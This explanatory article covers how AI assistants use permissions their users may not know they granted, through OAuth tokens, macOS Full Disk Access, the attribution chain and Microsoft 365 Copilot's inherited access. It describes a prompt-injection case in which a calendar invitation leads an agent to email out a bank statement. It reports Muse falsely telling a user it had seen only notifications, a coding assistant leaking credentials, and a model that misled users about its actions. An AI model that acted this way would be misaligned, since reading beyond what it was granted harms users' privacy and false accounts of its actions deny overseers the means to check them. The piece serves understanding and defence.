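# AI assistants that act unseen, using permissions their users do not know they hold

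## What it means for an assistant to act unseen with someone else's permissions

An AI assistant, also called an agent, is software built on a language model that can call tools to read data or act for a person. The tools are ordinary programs that, for example, search a mailbox, open files or add an event to a calendar. The assistant needs access to use them, and it usually gets this from the person it works for. Its requests then reach the mailbox or calendar in that person's name, even if the person is not watching or does not remember granting the access.

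### A question about a calendar

Suppose Nora types "what is on my calendar today?" into an assistant on her phone. She connected the assistant to her work calendar in March by pressing a button marked "Allow", and she has not thought about it since.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, and in programs like it. The software first combines the question with anything else the model may need, such as earlier messages, stored notes about Nora and descriptions of the available tools. The model uses this to produce a tool call, a short structured text that names the calendar tool and gives today's date. The software runs the tool and sends a request through a connector, the link between an assistant and another service. Nora sees none of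 this, except perhaps a line such as "Checking calendar".

The request includes an access token, a digital credential that lets a program use an account without the password. The calendar service issued it in March, when Nora pressed "Allow". The service now checks whether the token is still valid, which account it belongs to and whether it covers reading events. A permission is a rule in a computer system that lets a particular account or program read or change something. The permission behind this token covers every event in Nora's calendar, past and future. The check succeeds at once, and nothing changes on her screen.

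When the software then reads the calendar, the service returns today's events with their guest lists, dial-in codes and the notes that Nora's manager pasted into the two o'clock meeting. The software passes all of this to the model, which writes, "You have three meetings, the first at ten." Only this sentence is certain to reach Nora. Pirch and colleagues explain that how much of the rest a user can see depends on the messaging channel, the software behind it and a setting for the level of detail. The hidden part can include sensitive data.

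A principal is the person or program in whose name a system carries out a request, so Nora was the principal when the calendar service carried out the request in her name. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and hence as the "unit of accountability". When Nora pressed "Allow", she delegated, which means she passed some of her authority to another. Delegation can have limits, but hers had few. She wanted to hear about her day, and the token opens the whole calendar. This kind of access is called inherited permission. The assistant has it because it runs as a person or under an earlier grant, rather than because someone gave it that access for the task at hand.

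If Nora later wants to know what the assistant read, she needs an audit log, which others can also check and which records who did what, when and on whose authority. A useful entry would name the assistant, the three events it read, the time and the permission granted in March. An entry with only "Nora, 8:41, read" would match the token but would not tell her that the assistant did the reading, or what it read.

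### Unseen activity and unnoticed permission

Nothing went wrong in Nora's request, because she asked for the reading and would remember, on reflection, having allowed it. In other cases, an assistant may read or act without any sign to the person at the time, which is silent operation. It may also use a permission that the person never understood or has forgotten. Either problem can occur without the other. The examples in the table are invented.

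| | Nora knows about the permission | Nora does not know about it, or has forgotten it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nora sees the activity** | She asks for today's meetings, and a status line shows that the assistant is reading her calendar. | She asks for today's meetings, and the status line shows the assistant searching an old mailbox that she connected two years ago. |
| **Nora sees nothing** | At 3 a.m. the assistant checks her calendar for clashes, as she told it to do every night. | At 3 a.m. the assistant searches the old mailbox for background on a meeting, finds a letter from a clinic and stores a note about it. |

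The search for the clinic letter, at the bottom right, is the hard case. When the status line names the old mailbox, Nora learns of the permission by watching the assistant use it, and she can withdraw it immediately. When the nightly check runs while she sleeps, she at least knows that it runs, so she knows where to look if a meeting disappears. She does not object to the search for the clinic letter because she does not see it, and she does not investigate later because she does not know that the assistant could reach that mailbox.

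Suppose that months afterwards the assistant mentions the clinic, and she starts to wonder. She can ask it what it did. Its answer is a self-report, an assistant's account of its own past actions, which the model generates when asked and which is not a record. She has reason to be wary of it. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 that had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions, Business Standard reported. She can also ask the mail service, but its records may show only that a program presented a valid token for her account.

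*Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, described this last difficulty half a century ago. In some systems, a guard checks the requester's name against a list. In others, the guard accepts any valid ticket, however the bearer got it, so accountability "can be difficult to pinpoint". An access token is much like such a ticket. A service can attach a name to each token it issues, but if that name is Nora's, the log still doesn't show whether she or the assistant acted.

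In principle, a log that named the assistant, the grant and the task would be enough to reconstruct the event. But somebody has to set up that log beforehand, and Pirch and colleagues found no system logging in three of the four assistants they compared and only partial logging in the fourth. Nora must also have some reason to open the log. In 1975, many computers already stored when each file was last used, and *Basic Principles* observed that such a record might help to expose unauthorized use if it was tamperproof and the owner received it.

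### Least privilege

Nora's token gives the assistant more access than her question requires. This violates the principle of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* lists it among eight design principles and likens it to the military rule of "need-to-know". The main argument for least privilege is that it limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also makes suspected misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs held that privilege and an auditor has fewer to examine.

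The same text helps explain why people discover excessive access so late. When a mistake refuses access, something stops working and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake that allows access may go unnoticed in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about faults in protection mechanisms, but an overly broad grant behaves the same way. Nora's token was too broad, so everything worked. If it had been too narrow, her first question would have failed and she would have looked for the reason.

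The principle is awkward for assistants because it assumes the task is known in advance. *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026) contrasts a backup program, which scans storage according to fixed rules, with an agent asked to find an invoice, check an email, compare both with a spreadsheet and prepare a reply. That one request may require access to files, applications, a browser and a way to send messages. Nora had no particular task in mind when she pressed "Allow", and permissions limited to that day's needs would have made the assistant nearly useless by the following week.

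This is a fair point against narrow permanent grants, but a much weaker one against narrow grants for each task or tool. Pirch and colleagues argue that a weather tool should have no access to private email, and that a text-summarizing tool should not be able to send network requests without authorization. They found few such limits in practice. IronClaw, which they chose to represent security-first designs, has a coarse system of four permissions for tools that run inside its restricted environment.

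An older suggestion, from *Basic Principles*, is to give one person two principals. Someone authorized to use very valuable information may sometimes want the computer for unrelated work. To prevent accidents, that person can then log in as a different principal, one without access to the valuable information. An assistant that always runs as its user lacks this protection.

### The confused deputy

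Least privilege concerns how much authority a program holds, but a program can also misapply authority it holds for good reason. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short memoir by a systems designer, is the standard account of this problem. Hardy calls it a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who used the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also gathered statistics about how people used the programming language, and the staff gave it permission to write files in SYSX so that it could save the statistics. SYSX also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed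 that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records, which were lost.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. Some came from the user who started it and some from the staff who had installed it, and the compiler had no way to specify which to use on which file. The deputy in his title is a program that acts for others. It is confused when a trick or a mistake leads it to use authority it holds for one purpose for a different one. Hardy does not say whether the user meant harm, and the bills would have been lost either way.

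Applying least privilege, by letting the compiler write only to the statistics file, would have saved the bills but not removed the fault. Hardy points out that the statistics file needs protection too, and a user could still have named it as the destination and destroyed the statistics. The staff tried adding a command that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would never apply the staff's authority to a destination the user chose. Hardy was senior architect at a company whose operating system was built on capabilities, so he was not neutral about the remedy, but his diagnosis does not depend on it.

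In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the new permission. Similarly, when Nora connects her mailbox, her calendar question and the software stay the same, but a calendar entry can now have effects that it could not have before. If a stranger sends her an invitation whose description contains an instruction to forward her latest bank statement to an outside address, the model receives that instruction along with Nora's question and may respond by calling the mail tool. Because the call carries a valid token, the mail service sends the email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. All four assistants that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, which makes it hard to separate Nora's requests from the stranger's.

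The milder form doesn't require a stranger. An assistant looking for a restaurant's address may search a mailbox that Nora connected only for her tax papers. An assistant is also harder to inspect than the compiler was. Hardy's colleagues could have examined every place in the code where the compiler wrote a file, though it would have taken a lot of work. In an assistant, the model chooses the tool calls while it runs, and the same written instructions can lead to different calls on different occasions.

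### What changed in 2026

Programs such as backup software have long run unattended with broad permissions. In 2026 companies began to offer the general public assistants that run continuously, interpret what they read and act on it.

Meta released Muse, a personal agent, in the United States on 8 September. It can connect to Gmail and to Apple and Google calendars (The Business Times, *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*), and it can keep working after the user closes the app (TelecomTalk, *Meta Muse AI App Surges in Popularity*). The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Muse passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days (EconoTimes, *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*, 2026). Downloads overstate use, and the firm puts retention after seven days at 30 percent, but that still leaves many people with an agent attached to their accounts.

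SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, opened a beta version of its Grok Bot to paying subscribers on 11 August. *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) promises agents that sign into the tools a person already uses and "only come back when something needs your approval". A schedule, an event or another Bot can start the work, and SpaceXAI expects more of it to begin with no user present, according to *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which do read-only research in connected apps when they have no assigned task.

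These companies do ask for consent at certain points. Meta says that purchases and sending emails need the user's approval, and OpenAI says the same of changing passwords and permanently deleting data. These actions all change something in the world or in an account, so requiring approval for them would not have stopped the 3 a.m. search of Nora's old mailbox, which only involved reading. Protection against such reading depends almost entirely on the original grant of permission, and people may not know what they granted. In the autumn of 2026, days after a dispute over whether Muse had read a journalist's private messages without clear permission, Apple announced stricter controls on the broadest permission in macOS. According to Shivam, the company acknowledged that some developers use this permission in ways that can expose files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully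 understanding its scope.

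## How an assistant gains access to a personal computer

Apple promised to tighten Full Disk Access, the macOS setting that lets an app read nearly all data on a Mac, including mail and messages. An app needs this permission only for data that Apple has put behind extra checks. It can read much of the rest as soon as somebody opens it, because it runs with that person's rights.

### What a program on a Mac may read

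Suppose Nora installs an assistant on her Mac and opens it. macOS starts a process, which is a running copy of the program, and labels it with her user account. Each time the process tries to open a file, the system compares that label with the file's owner and with a short set of rules on who may read or change the file. Nora owns her letters and downloads, so the check succeeds for all of them. It fails for the private folders of her husband, who has his own account on the same Mac. These rules date from computers that many people shared, and they protect users from one another but not from programs they start themselves.

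TidBITS's *Mojave’s New Security and Privacy Protections Face Usability Challenges* (2018) describes the traditional access of Mac apps as "near-unfettered". Apple had begun running apps from its own store in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks access to most of the user's files, but programs from other sources could run without one. In 2018, with macOS Mojave, Apple extended a further layer of privacy checks to every app.

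That layer is Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). According to *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024), it manages which applications a user has permitted to reach sensitive resources, including the camera, the user's location, photos, contacts, calendars, and files in the desktop, documents and downloads folders. It also covers data that belongs to other developers' applications. It did not in 2018, when TidBITS warned that a calendar in Microsoft Outlook would get no special protection.

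Nora's assistant therefore has to pass two checks when it first tries to read the calendar on her Mac. Her account owns the data, so the ownership check succeeds. TCC finds no earlier decision about this app and her calendar, so macOS shows her a prompt. If she allows access, the system stores her answer and allows the app to read the calendar from then on.

macOS can also grant access to folders without a prompt. The Eclectic Light Company, a website about how Macs work, distinguishes a user's intent from a user's consent in *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025). When Nora picks a file in the Open dialog, drags it onto an app or double-clicks it, macOS treats the gesture as her intent and shows no prompt. A tool that searches all of her Documents folder cannot get a gesture for each file, so it needs her consent. An assistant that chooses its own files needs her consent for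 the same reason. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* states that macOS has required consent for access to Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes since version 10.15.

A single selection can give an app access to a whole folder, though, and the settings do not always show it. Michael Tsai (2026), a Mac developer, quotes a finding by Howard Oakley, who runs The Eclectic Light Company. When a user selects a protected folder in the Open dialog, macOS lifts the restriction on that folder for the app. The privacy settings neither control nor display the change, so they can list the app as blocked from a folder it can read. The access seems to be permanent unless the user types an obscure command and restarts the Mac. Users who once selected the Documents folder for an assistant may therefore see incorrect information when they check the settings to find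 out what it can reach.

### Full Disk Access

The privacy checks also cover messages, mail and Safari data, but Apple gave these no prompt of their own. TidBITS explains that an app can read them only if it is on the Full Disk Access list. So Nora never gets a prompt about whether an assistant may read her messages. She can only block access to all of this data or allow access to all of it, along with the protected folders, her Time Machine backups and some administrative settings. Full Disk Access lifts the privacy checks on stored data but doesn't change the ownership rules, so the assistant still can't open her husband's folders.

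Apple says Full Disk Access exists because backup apps could not work properly without it. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, objects that many other kinds of app depend on it because macOS offers them no narrower way to do their job. All but one of his own apps use it. His spam filter needs the user's mail, but the setting also gives it access to their messages and browsing history, which it does not need. Stricter rules would hurt Tsai, so he has a stake in the argument, but anyone with a Mac can confirm that the setting cannot be limited to certain kinds of data.

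Tenable's *2.6.2.1 Audit Full Disk Access for Applications*, a checklist for administrators, recommends reserving Full Disk Access for verified developers with an operational need, such as security monitoring, and reviewing it regularly. But Oakley's site observed in April 2026 that people misunderstand the protected folders and end up granting the permission unnecessarily. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that OpenClaw, dots and Muse often encourage users to grant it, and that some people keep a separate machine for their agents because of the risk.

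An app cannot switch the setting on by itself, according to the documentation for *FullDiskAccess*, a code library for Mac apps whose developer used six virtual machines to test how different versions of macOS behave. The app can open the right page of System Settings and give instructions, but a person has to flip the switch. Tsai points out that the instructions therefore come from the app that wants the access. Once the app has access, the user has no way to see what it does with it. An app that asked for the setting in order to read mail could also tamper with the backups.

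A permission can also remain after the user can no longer see it. In 2019 The Eclectic Light Company reported that when a user uninstalled an app, macOS Mojave removed it from the privacy list but kept its permissions, and restored them without notice if the user reinstalled the app. Tsai considers Full Disk Access virtually unchanged in the eight years since its introduction. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that Apple has since added a much blunter warning to a test version of macOS. The old arrangement still applied in September 2026.

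### How one program inherits another's access

Many tools have no window to show a prompt. People start them by typing a command into Terminal, the Mac's app for text commands, or another app starts them in the background. To decide what such a tool may read, macOS follows a chain from the tool back to an app with a graphical interface and applies that app's permissions. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) calls this the attribution chain.

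*Why all this privacy protection?* (2025), from the same site, describes an app that builds a keyword index using a command-line tool, which needs to read the Documents folder. The tool can get consent only through the app that started it. If the user runs the same tool from Terminal, macOS checks Terminal's permissions instead, and many people give Terminal Full Disk Access for this reason.

Developers often start a coding assistant by typing its name into Terminal, and the assistant then starts further commands to search folders or run tests. Because these commands trace back to Terminal, the assistant gets Terminal's permissions. If a developer gave Terminal Full Disk Access two years ago for a backup script, the assistant now has it too, though the developer never decided to give it that access. The list in System Settings still shows only Terminal.

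On macOS, as on other Unix-like systems, a new program also receives a copy of its parent's environment variables unless the parent's programmer arranges otherwise. These are named values that programs can look up, such as the preferred language or the folder for temporary files. Developers often keep passwords and access tokens in these variables, or in a configuration file in the project folder, to keep them out of the source code. macOS shows no prompt when a program reads its own environment variables, and it restricts access to a configuration file only if the file is in a protected folder. An assistant that starts in the project folder can usually read both with the user's ordinary rights.

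TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case that NordLayer observed through one of the security products it sells. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file that held an access token for GitLab, a service for storing and reviewing code. The file also held passwords for live systems, a token for an internal human resources system, and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service.

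When the model runs on a provider's servers, a password that the assistant reads on the engineer's computer is usually sent to those servers within moments. The assistant later found a fresh copy of the project that lacked the configuration file. It then read all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords, and wrote a message that acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the passwords.

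NordLayer profits from worry about such incidents, and TechRadar's account names no customer, includes no independent confirmation and doesn't mention any misuse of the passwords. The case is still plausible because it didn't require a malfunction. macOS and similar systems grant access to whole files, not individual lines, so an assistant with good reason to read the GitLab token could also read the production passwords in the same file. Only the people who put them in that file could have stored them separately. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer says that engineers frequently tell assistants to fetch credentials directly. Sophie Alpert (2025), a software engineer, argues that companies would do better to give agents their own credentials, which need not carry all the permissions of the user who starts the agent.

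### The dispute over Muse and Jason Aten's messages

Within days of Muse's release, Meta added a Mac app that can work with Messages, Calendar, Notes and Mail. Digital Trends' *Meta’s new AI agent can now get things done across your Mac* reports that Meta lets users decide whether to grant Full Disk Access. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse does much of its work on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that each user gets on Meta's infrastructure. Messages that Muse reads on a Mac can therefore end up on Meta's servers. Meta told Axios that people can set narrow permissions, for instance by separating read from write access. However, those settings are part of Meta's software, and macOS enforces only Full Disk Access for the Messages database.

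Jason Aten, a technology columnist for *Inc.*, installed Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac mini that he keeps for testing agents. On 19 September, according to the timeline in Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*, Muse sent him a notification with an idea for a column. The idea came from a conversation about the new iPhones that he was having with Stephen Robles, his podcast co-host, in Apple's Messages app. The notification also mentioned a message from his editor about a column for Monday. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes Aten as writing that he had not asked for anything like this and remembered choosing not to give Muse his messages.

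Aten asked Muse how it knew about a conversation. Muse replied that the Mac app had picked up incoming notifications and that it had no access to his chat history, according to *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* in Tom's Hardware. Aten then found that a message-syncing feature was active and had reached row 187,462 of his Messages database.

The sync may have covered fewer messages than the number suggests. Messages stores texts in a database that numbers its rows in ascending order, and the figure marks how far the sync had reached. Deleted messages leave gaps in the numbering, and a program can begin a sync near the newest row instead of the first. Aten wrote that he wasn't sure how many messages the figure represented. It is still strong evidence against Muse's answer, because a program that only watched notifications would not need to record its place in the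 database.

Meta replied on 30 September. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said Muse cannot read messages unless the user has switched on both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages connector in Muse, NDTV Profit reports. David Singleton, another Meta executive, said users must complete several permission steps and that even a bug in the app could not bypass these protections. He also said Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

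Aten disputed this, saying that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse did not appear in the list, according to Centrum.cz. In a second column, he wrote that he had "explicitly declined to connect Messages" and later found it switched on in Muse's settings. Heer (2026) quotes the column in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* and still finds the story confusing because Aten does not clearly describe the circumstances.

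In *Muse privacy and trust*, Mac developer Manton Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own app, which like Muse runs outside the sandbox, to try to read the Messages database on his Mac. macOS blocked it. He then tried to have the app control Terminal and use Terminal's access, but this brought up another prompt, which he thinks Aten would have noticed. A tool that someone starts from Terminal inherits Terminal's access through the attribution chain, but an app that tries to control Terminal from outside needs separate approval.

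Jeff Johnson recorded the first run of the Muse app on a virtual Mac. In the passages that Tsai quotes, Johnson explains that the app can only open the Full Disk Access page, where the user has to grant access by hand. If Muse could read the database without that access, he writes, that would be an unknown security hole in macOS. Johnson has no doubt that Aten granted the access and is refusing to admit it.

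Tsai takes a similar but gentler view. He thinks Muse asked Aten to enable Full Disk Access, and that Aten either does not remember doing so or did not understand what he was doing. Muse takes new users to the settings page, so a person could easily turn on access as one more step of the installation.

The tests make it likely that Full Disk Access was on, but they are not conclusive, because neither developer examined Aten's Mac and macOS may have an unknown security hole. Aten's statement about the list is also hard to reconcile with Meta's account, because an app with the permission should normally appear there. The entry may have disappeared before he looked, as entries did in Mojave when a user removed an app, but nobody has reported that he removed Muse.

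Neither test covered the Messages connector, a switch in Meta's own software that macOS does not guard. A fault in that software could turn the connector on against the user's choice. Aten might have granted Full Disk Access so that Muse could work with his files and declined the Messages connector, only for a bug or a stray click to turn it on. This is conjecture, but it would explain why he remembers a refusal so clearly, and it does not require a security flaw in macOS.

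It is reasonably certain that Muse's explanation was false, since Meta concedes this, and that Meta disputes the claim that permission was lacking but not that Aten received the notification. Nobody has established whether Full Disk Access was on that day, who or what switched on the connector, or how many messages reached Meta.

Dated records of both settings would have answered most of this. macOS 15.4 added TCC events to Endpoint Security, Apple's interface for security software, according to a March 2025 headline in Tsai's *Posts Tagged “Transparency Consent and Control (TCC)”*. If Aten had already installed a monitoring program that stored those events, it could have shown when Muse received Full Disk Access. The record for the connector would have to come from Meta and show when the setting changed, which device and action changed it, and which rows Muse then read. Meta advertises an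 audit trail for Muse, but the published accounts of the dispute cite no entry from it. Even complete records could show only that Aten flipped a switch, and could not settle Tsai's suggestion that he did not understand it.

### Full access for Gemini

Google has been preparing a similarly broad option for its assistant, Gemini. In October 2026 ITPro's *New Google Gemini setting could give AI tool broad access* described a setting that the news tracker TestingCatalog had found under "Additional sandbox options". It would let Gemini read, create, change or delete files anywhere on a Mac, including outside the folders the user has connected. Gemini could also exchange data over the network without approval for each connection, use websites where the user is logged in, and act through Mail, Safari or Messages. Gemini would still ask before buying something, creating an account, accepting legal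 terms or modifying sensitive information about the user.

When ITPro wrote, Google had not enabled the option, had given no date for it and did not answer the magazine's questions. ITPro does not explain how the option would work with the checks in macOS. A switch inside Gemini cannot grant Full Disk Access, so the user would still have to do that in System Settings, and Reece's experiment suggests that macOS would show a further prompt before Gemini could control another app. ITPro's description also covers files that belong to other people on the same device. On a Mac with separate accounts, file ownership rules would normally stop Gemini from reading these, but if a family shares one login, Gemini could read them all.

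## How an assistant gains access through work accounts and connected apps

On a Mac, the operating system checks what an assistant may open. Most of Nora's work files are on Microsoft's servers, where the service that stores them does the checking. Her employer, a company of 500 people, uses Microsoft 365, which includes email, a chat program called Teams, and SharePoint, where each team or project keeps its files on its own site. The company also pays for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using all of these emails, chats and files.

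Copilot has access to Nora's emails, files, chats and meetings, even though she never connected it to them. Microsoft turns this access on by default for users with a Copilot licence. Nora can turn it off with a button in the app, but the button covers all of her work data at once.

### How Copilot answers a question

If Nora asks Copilot, "How much have we set aside for pay rises?", it can search quickly because Microsoft has already indexed her company's files. Microsoft says the index covers the text-based files in an organization's SharePoint and represents their content as lists of numbers called vectors. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search for praise of a supplier can find a message that contains only the word "amazed". Indexing starts automatically, and administrators cannot switch it off, although they can exclude individual sites.

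Copilot searches this index and Nora's mailbox for anything related to her question. Because the index includes many files that Nora isn't allowed to open, the software filters the results by her permissions. Microsoft explains how developers can build a similar filter into their own search tools. In such a tool, the index stores a list of permitted users and groups with each document, and a search returns only the documents whose list includes the person asking or a group they belong to.

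Copilot then adds the passages it found to Nora's question, a step Microsoft calls grounding, and sends everything to a language model, which writes the answer. The answer includes citations, so if the figure came from a budget file Nora has never opened, she may first learn that the file exists from the citation.

The filter checks only whether Nora may open a file, not whether she has ever opened it, knows it exists or needs it for her question. Copilot therefore inherits every permission her account has gained since she joined the company.

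### Files that employees can open but have never seen

Many of these permissions come from membership in large groups. SharePoint has a ready-made group called "everyone except external users", which includes all employees. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) lists it among the common causes of oversharing, which means giving people more access than they should have. If a site owner adds this group so that all employees can read the holiday calendar, they can usually also read anything saved on the site later. Microsoft has noticed that people do not always check who can open a folder before uploading a file to it.

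A SharePoint folder can also be open to more people than the site it is on. It normally inherits its permissions from the site, but somebody can share it separately. Microsoft calls this broken permission inheritance. If the finance team once shared a folder with Nora's department for a joint project, her department can still open it after an administrator restricts the rest of the finance site. The department can also open any files added to the folder later.

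Company-wide sharing links are a smaller problem than they seem, because Copilot cannot use a linked file for an employee until that employee has activated the link, normally by opening it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) describes a test with a document about an invented camera. When the tester used a second account, Copilot found nothing about the camera until the tester opened the link from that account.

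However, when somebody sends such a link to individual colleagues in an Outlook email or a Teams chat, Microsoft activates it automatically for up to 100 of them. So Nora may have access to a file because of an email she deleted unread. Microsoft planned to introduce an expiry option in March 2026 to let administrators limit how long this access lasts, according to its *Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links*.

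The following invented figures show how these permissions might add up for Nora.

| Where the files are | Why Nora can open them | Files | Sensitive files | Files she has opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her team's site | She is a member | 3,000 | 20 | 350 |
| Two finished projects | Nobody removed her from the groups | 6,000 | 30 | 0 |
| The planning site | Its owner let in all employees | 30,000 | 140 | 40 |
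| One folder on the finance site | Somebody shared it with her department | 900 | 60 | 0 |
| Files from sharing links | Colleagues sent her the links | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **40,000** | **260** | **400** |

Nora has opened 1 percent of the files that Copilot can search for her. If 15 of the files she opened were sensitive, there are another 245 sensitive files that she could open but never has. These make up well under 1 percent of the total, but the risk is higher than that share suggests because Copilot picks files related to the question. A question about pay rises leads to files about pay, many of which will be sensitive.

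The table also shows why the problem is hard to fix. If an administrator blocks Nora from the planning site, she loses three quarters of the files but keeps access to 120 of the 260 sensitive ones. Half of these are in the finance folder, which is easy to overlook because it holds only about 2 percent of all the files.

### Whether Copilot adds to the risk

Microsoft says Copilot gives nobody new access, and many administrators agree. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that companies failed to control their permissions for years and that Copilot only made the result impossible to ignore.

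When an employee such as Nora uses Copilot alone, it does not change the permissions of any file, and its filter should keep files she may not open out of her results. The claim that Copilot only reveals bad settings is less convincing, because some of the settings were reasonable when people made them. Nora's company may have left her in the groups for finished projects in case a client called with a question, without expecting her to read through 6,000 files.

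Critics argue that easy search turns this unused access into real exposure. *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, a post by the security researcher ad-cloud-sec about a similar assistant, describes excess access as "inert" before AI connectors because people did not know the sites existed. Petri accepts this point but blames the permissions. It gives the example of a finance analyst who could always have opened a spreadsheet of bonuses but never looked for it. She now gets it when she asks Copilot to summarize pay trends.

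Even without Copilot, Nora could have typed "bonus" into Microsoft 365's search at any time, because it already covered the files each user could open. Copilot makes a difference because it searches by meaning, combines several files in one answer and can bring up a sensitive file when the user was not looking for one.

It is unclear how often this happens, and neither Petri nor ad-cloud-sec counts cases. Petri cites an estimate by Concentric AI, a vendor, that 16 percent of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 organization is overshared. That estimate covers what people could open, not what Copilot has shown them. A better test would follow one group of employees and compare how many sensitive files they had never opened appeared in their ordinary searches with how many appeared in Copilot's answers.

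Microsoft offers a feature called Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a SharePoint site from Copilot and from organization-wide search without changing employees' permissions. This supports the critics to some extent, because Microsoft would have little reason to offer the feature if easy search added no risk. At first, Copilot could still find files on a hidden site if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared them. Microsoft (2026) planned to close this gap between late July and September.

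Both sides therefore have a good case, since one is talking about who may open a file and the other about how likely someone is to see it. Correcting the permissions would deal with both problems, but that may take a large organization a long time. Petri sensibly recommends hiding the most sensitive sites from Copilot first and then working through the permissions.

### Confidential emails in Copilot Chat

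Companies can also restrict Copilot with labels. If an employee labels an email or document "Confidential", a data loss prevention policy (a rule for handling sensitive content) bars Copilot from using it, even if the person asking is allowed to read it. In early 2026, this restriction failed for some emails.

A code error allowed Copilot Chat, the chat window of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, to use labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and it was rolling out a fix by 10 February, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* gives the same January date and places the fault in the "work tab" of Copilot Chat.

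Microsoft confirmed the fault to the BBC, saying in a statement quoted by GMX that it affected emails "authored by a user" and stored in those two folders in desktop Outlook. Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) presumes that Copilot could also read incoming messages in the same threads. This is plausible, because a reply often contains the message it answers. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reports that the UK's National Health Service flagged the problem internally and that Microsoft had not disclosed how many organizations it affected.

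Microsoft also said that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren’t already authorised to see", Ada Derana reports. This is probably true, since people received summaries of emails from their own folders. But the policy was meant to keep the text away from Copilot, and it failed. Microsoft's further claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is generous, because Copilot did not follow the rules that were still in the settings.

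A fault like this is easy to miss because the user gets a useful answer when the assistant should have refused. Office 365 for IT Pros learned of the fault from a reader's comment, although it had affected the site's own organization. After the fix, the site tested Copilot with a labelled email about a fictitious Project Bunny. Copilot replied that it had found the email but could not disclose the contents.

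### How a connector gets its access

Copilot is part of Microsoft 365, but an assistant from another company needs a connector. Most connectors use OAuth, a standard way for one service to issue access tokens to another. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has a Microsoft 365 connector that works this way.

When Nora clicks "Connect" in Claude, her browser opens a Microsoft sign-in page. In an ordinary OAuth flow, Microsoft would show her the permissions, called scopes, that the connector requests and ask her to accept them. Mail.Read, for example, lets the connector read her email, and Files.Read.All lets it read every file that she can open. A scope usually covers a kind of data rather than a task, so Nora cannot choose one for "emails about Thursday's trip". Anthropic also does not support limiting the connector to particular SharePoint sites.

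Once Nora has connected, Anthropic's servers hold two kinds of token for her account. The access token typically expires within 60 to 90 minutes. The refresh token lets the software obtain new access tokens without asking her again. According to Anthropic, it expires by default after 90 days without use. Access therefore lapses if Nora forgets about the connector and nothing uses it, but it can continue for years if she once set up a task that checks her mail every night.

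Nora can end the assistant's access by disconnecting the account. An administrator can also revoke a single permission, such as the one for email, for the whole company. Either step stops further reading, but Anthropic retains the connector's earlier results in stored chats.

Unlike in the ordinary flow, a senior administrator at Nora's company must first accept the scopes for the whole organization. According to Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*, other employees then "won't see the consent prompt". Nora still decides to connect her account, but she signs in without seeing what the connector may read.

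A reasonable argument for this is that an administrator can judge the list of nearly 40 scopes better than most employees can. Even Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026), written by specialists, calls the set "terribly extensive" at first glance, before noting that Claude can reach only what the signed-in user can. But the administrator knows little about what has accumulated in Nora's mailbox, and Nora knows little about the scopes, so nobody in the company is likely to consider the two together.

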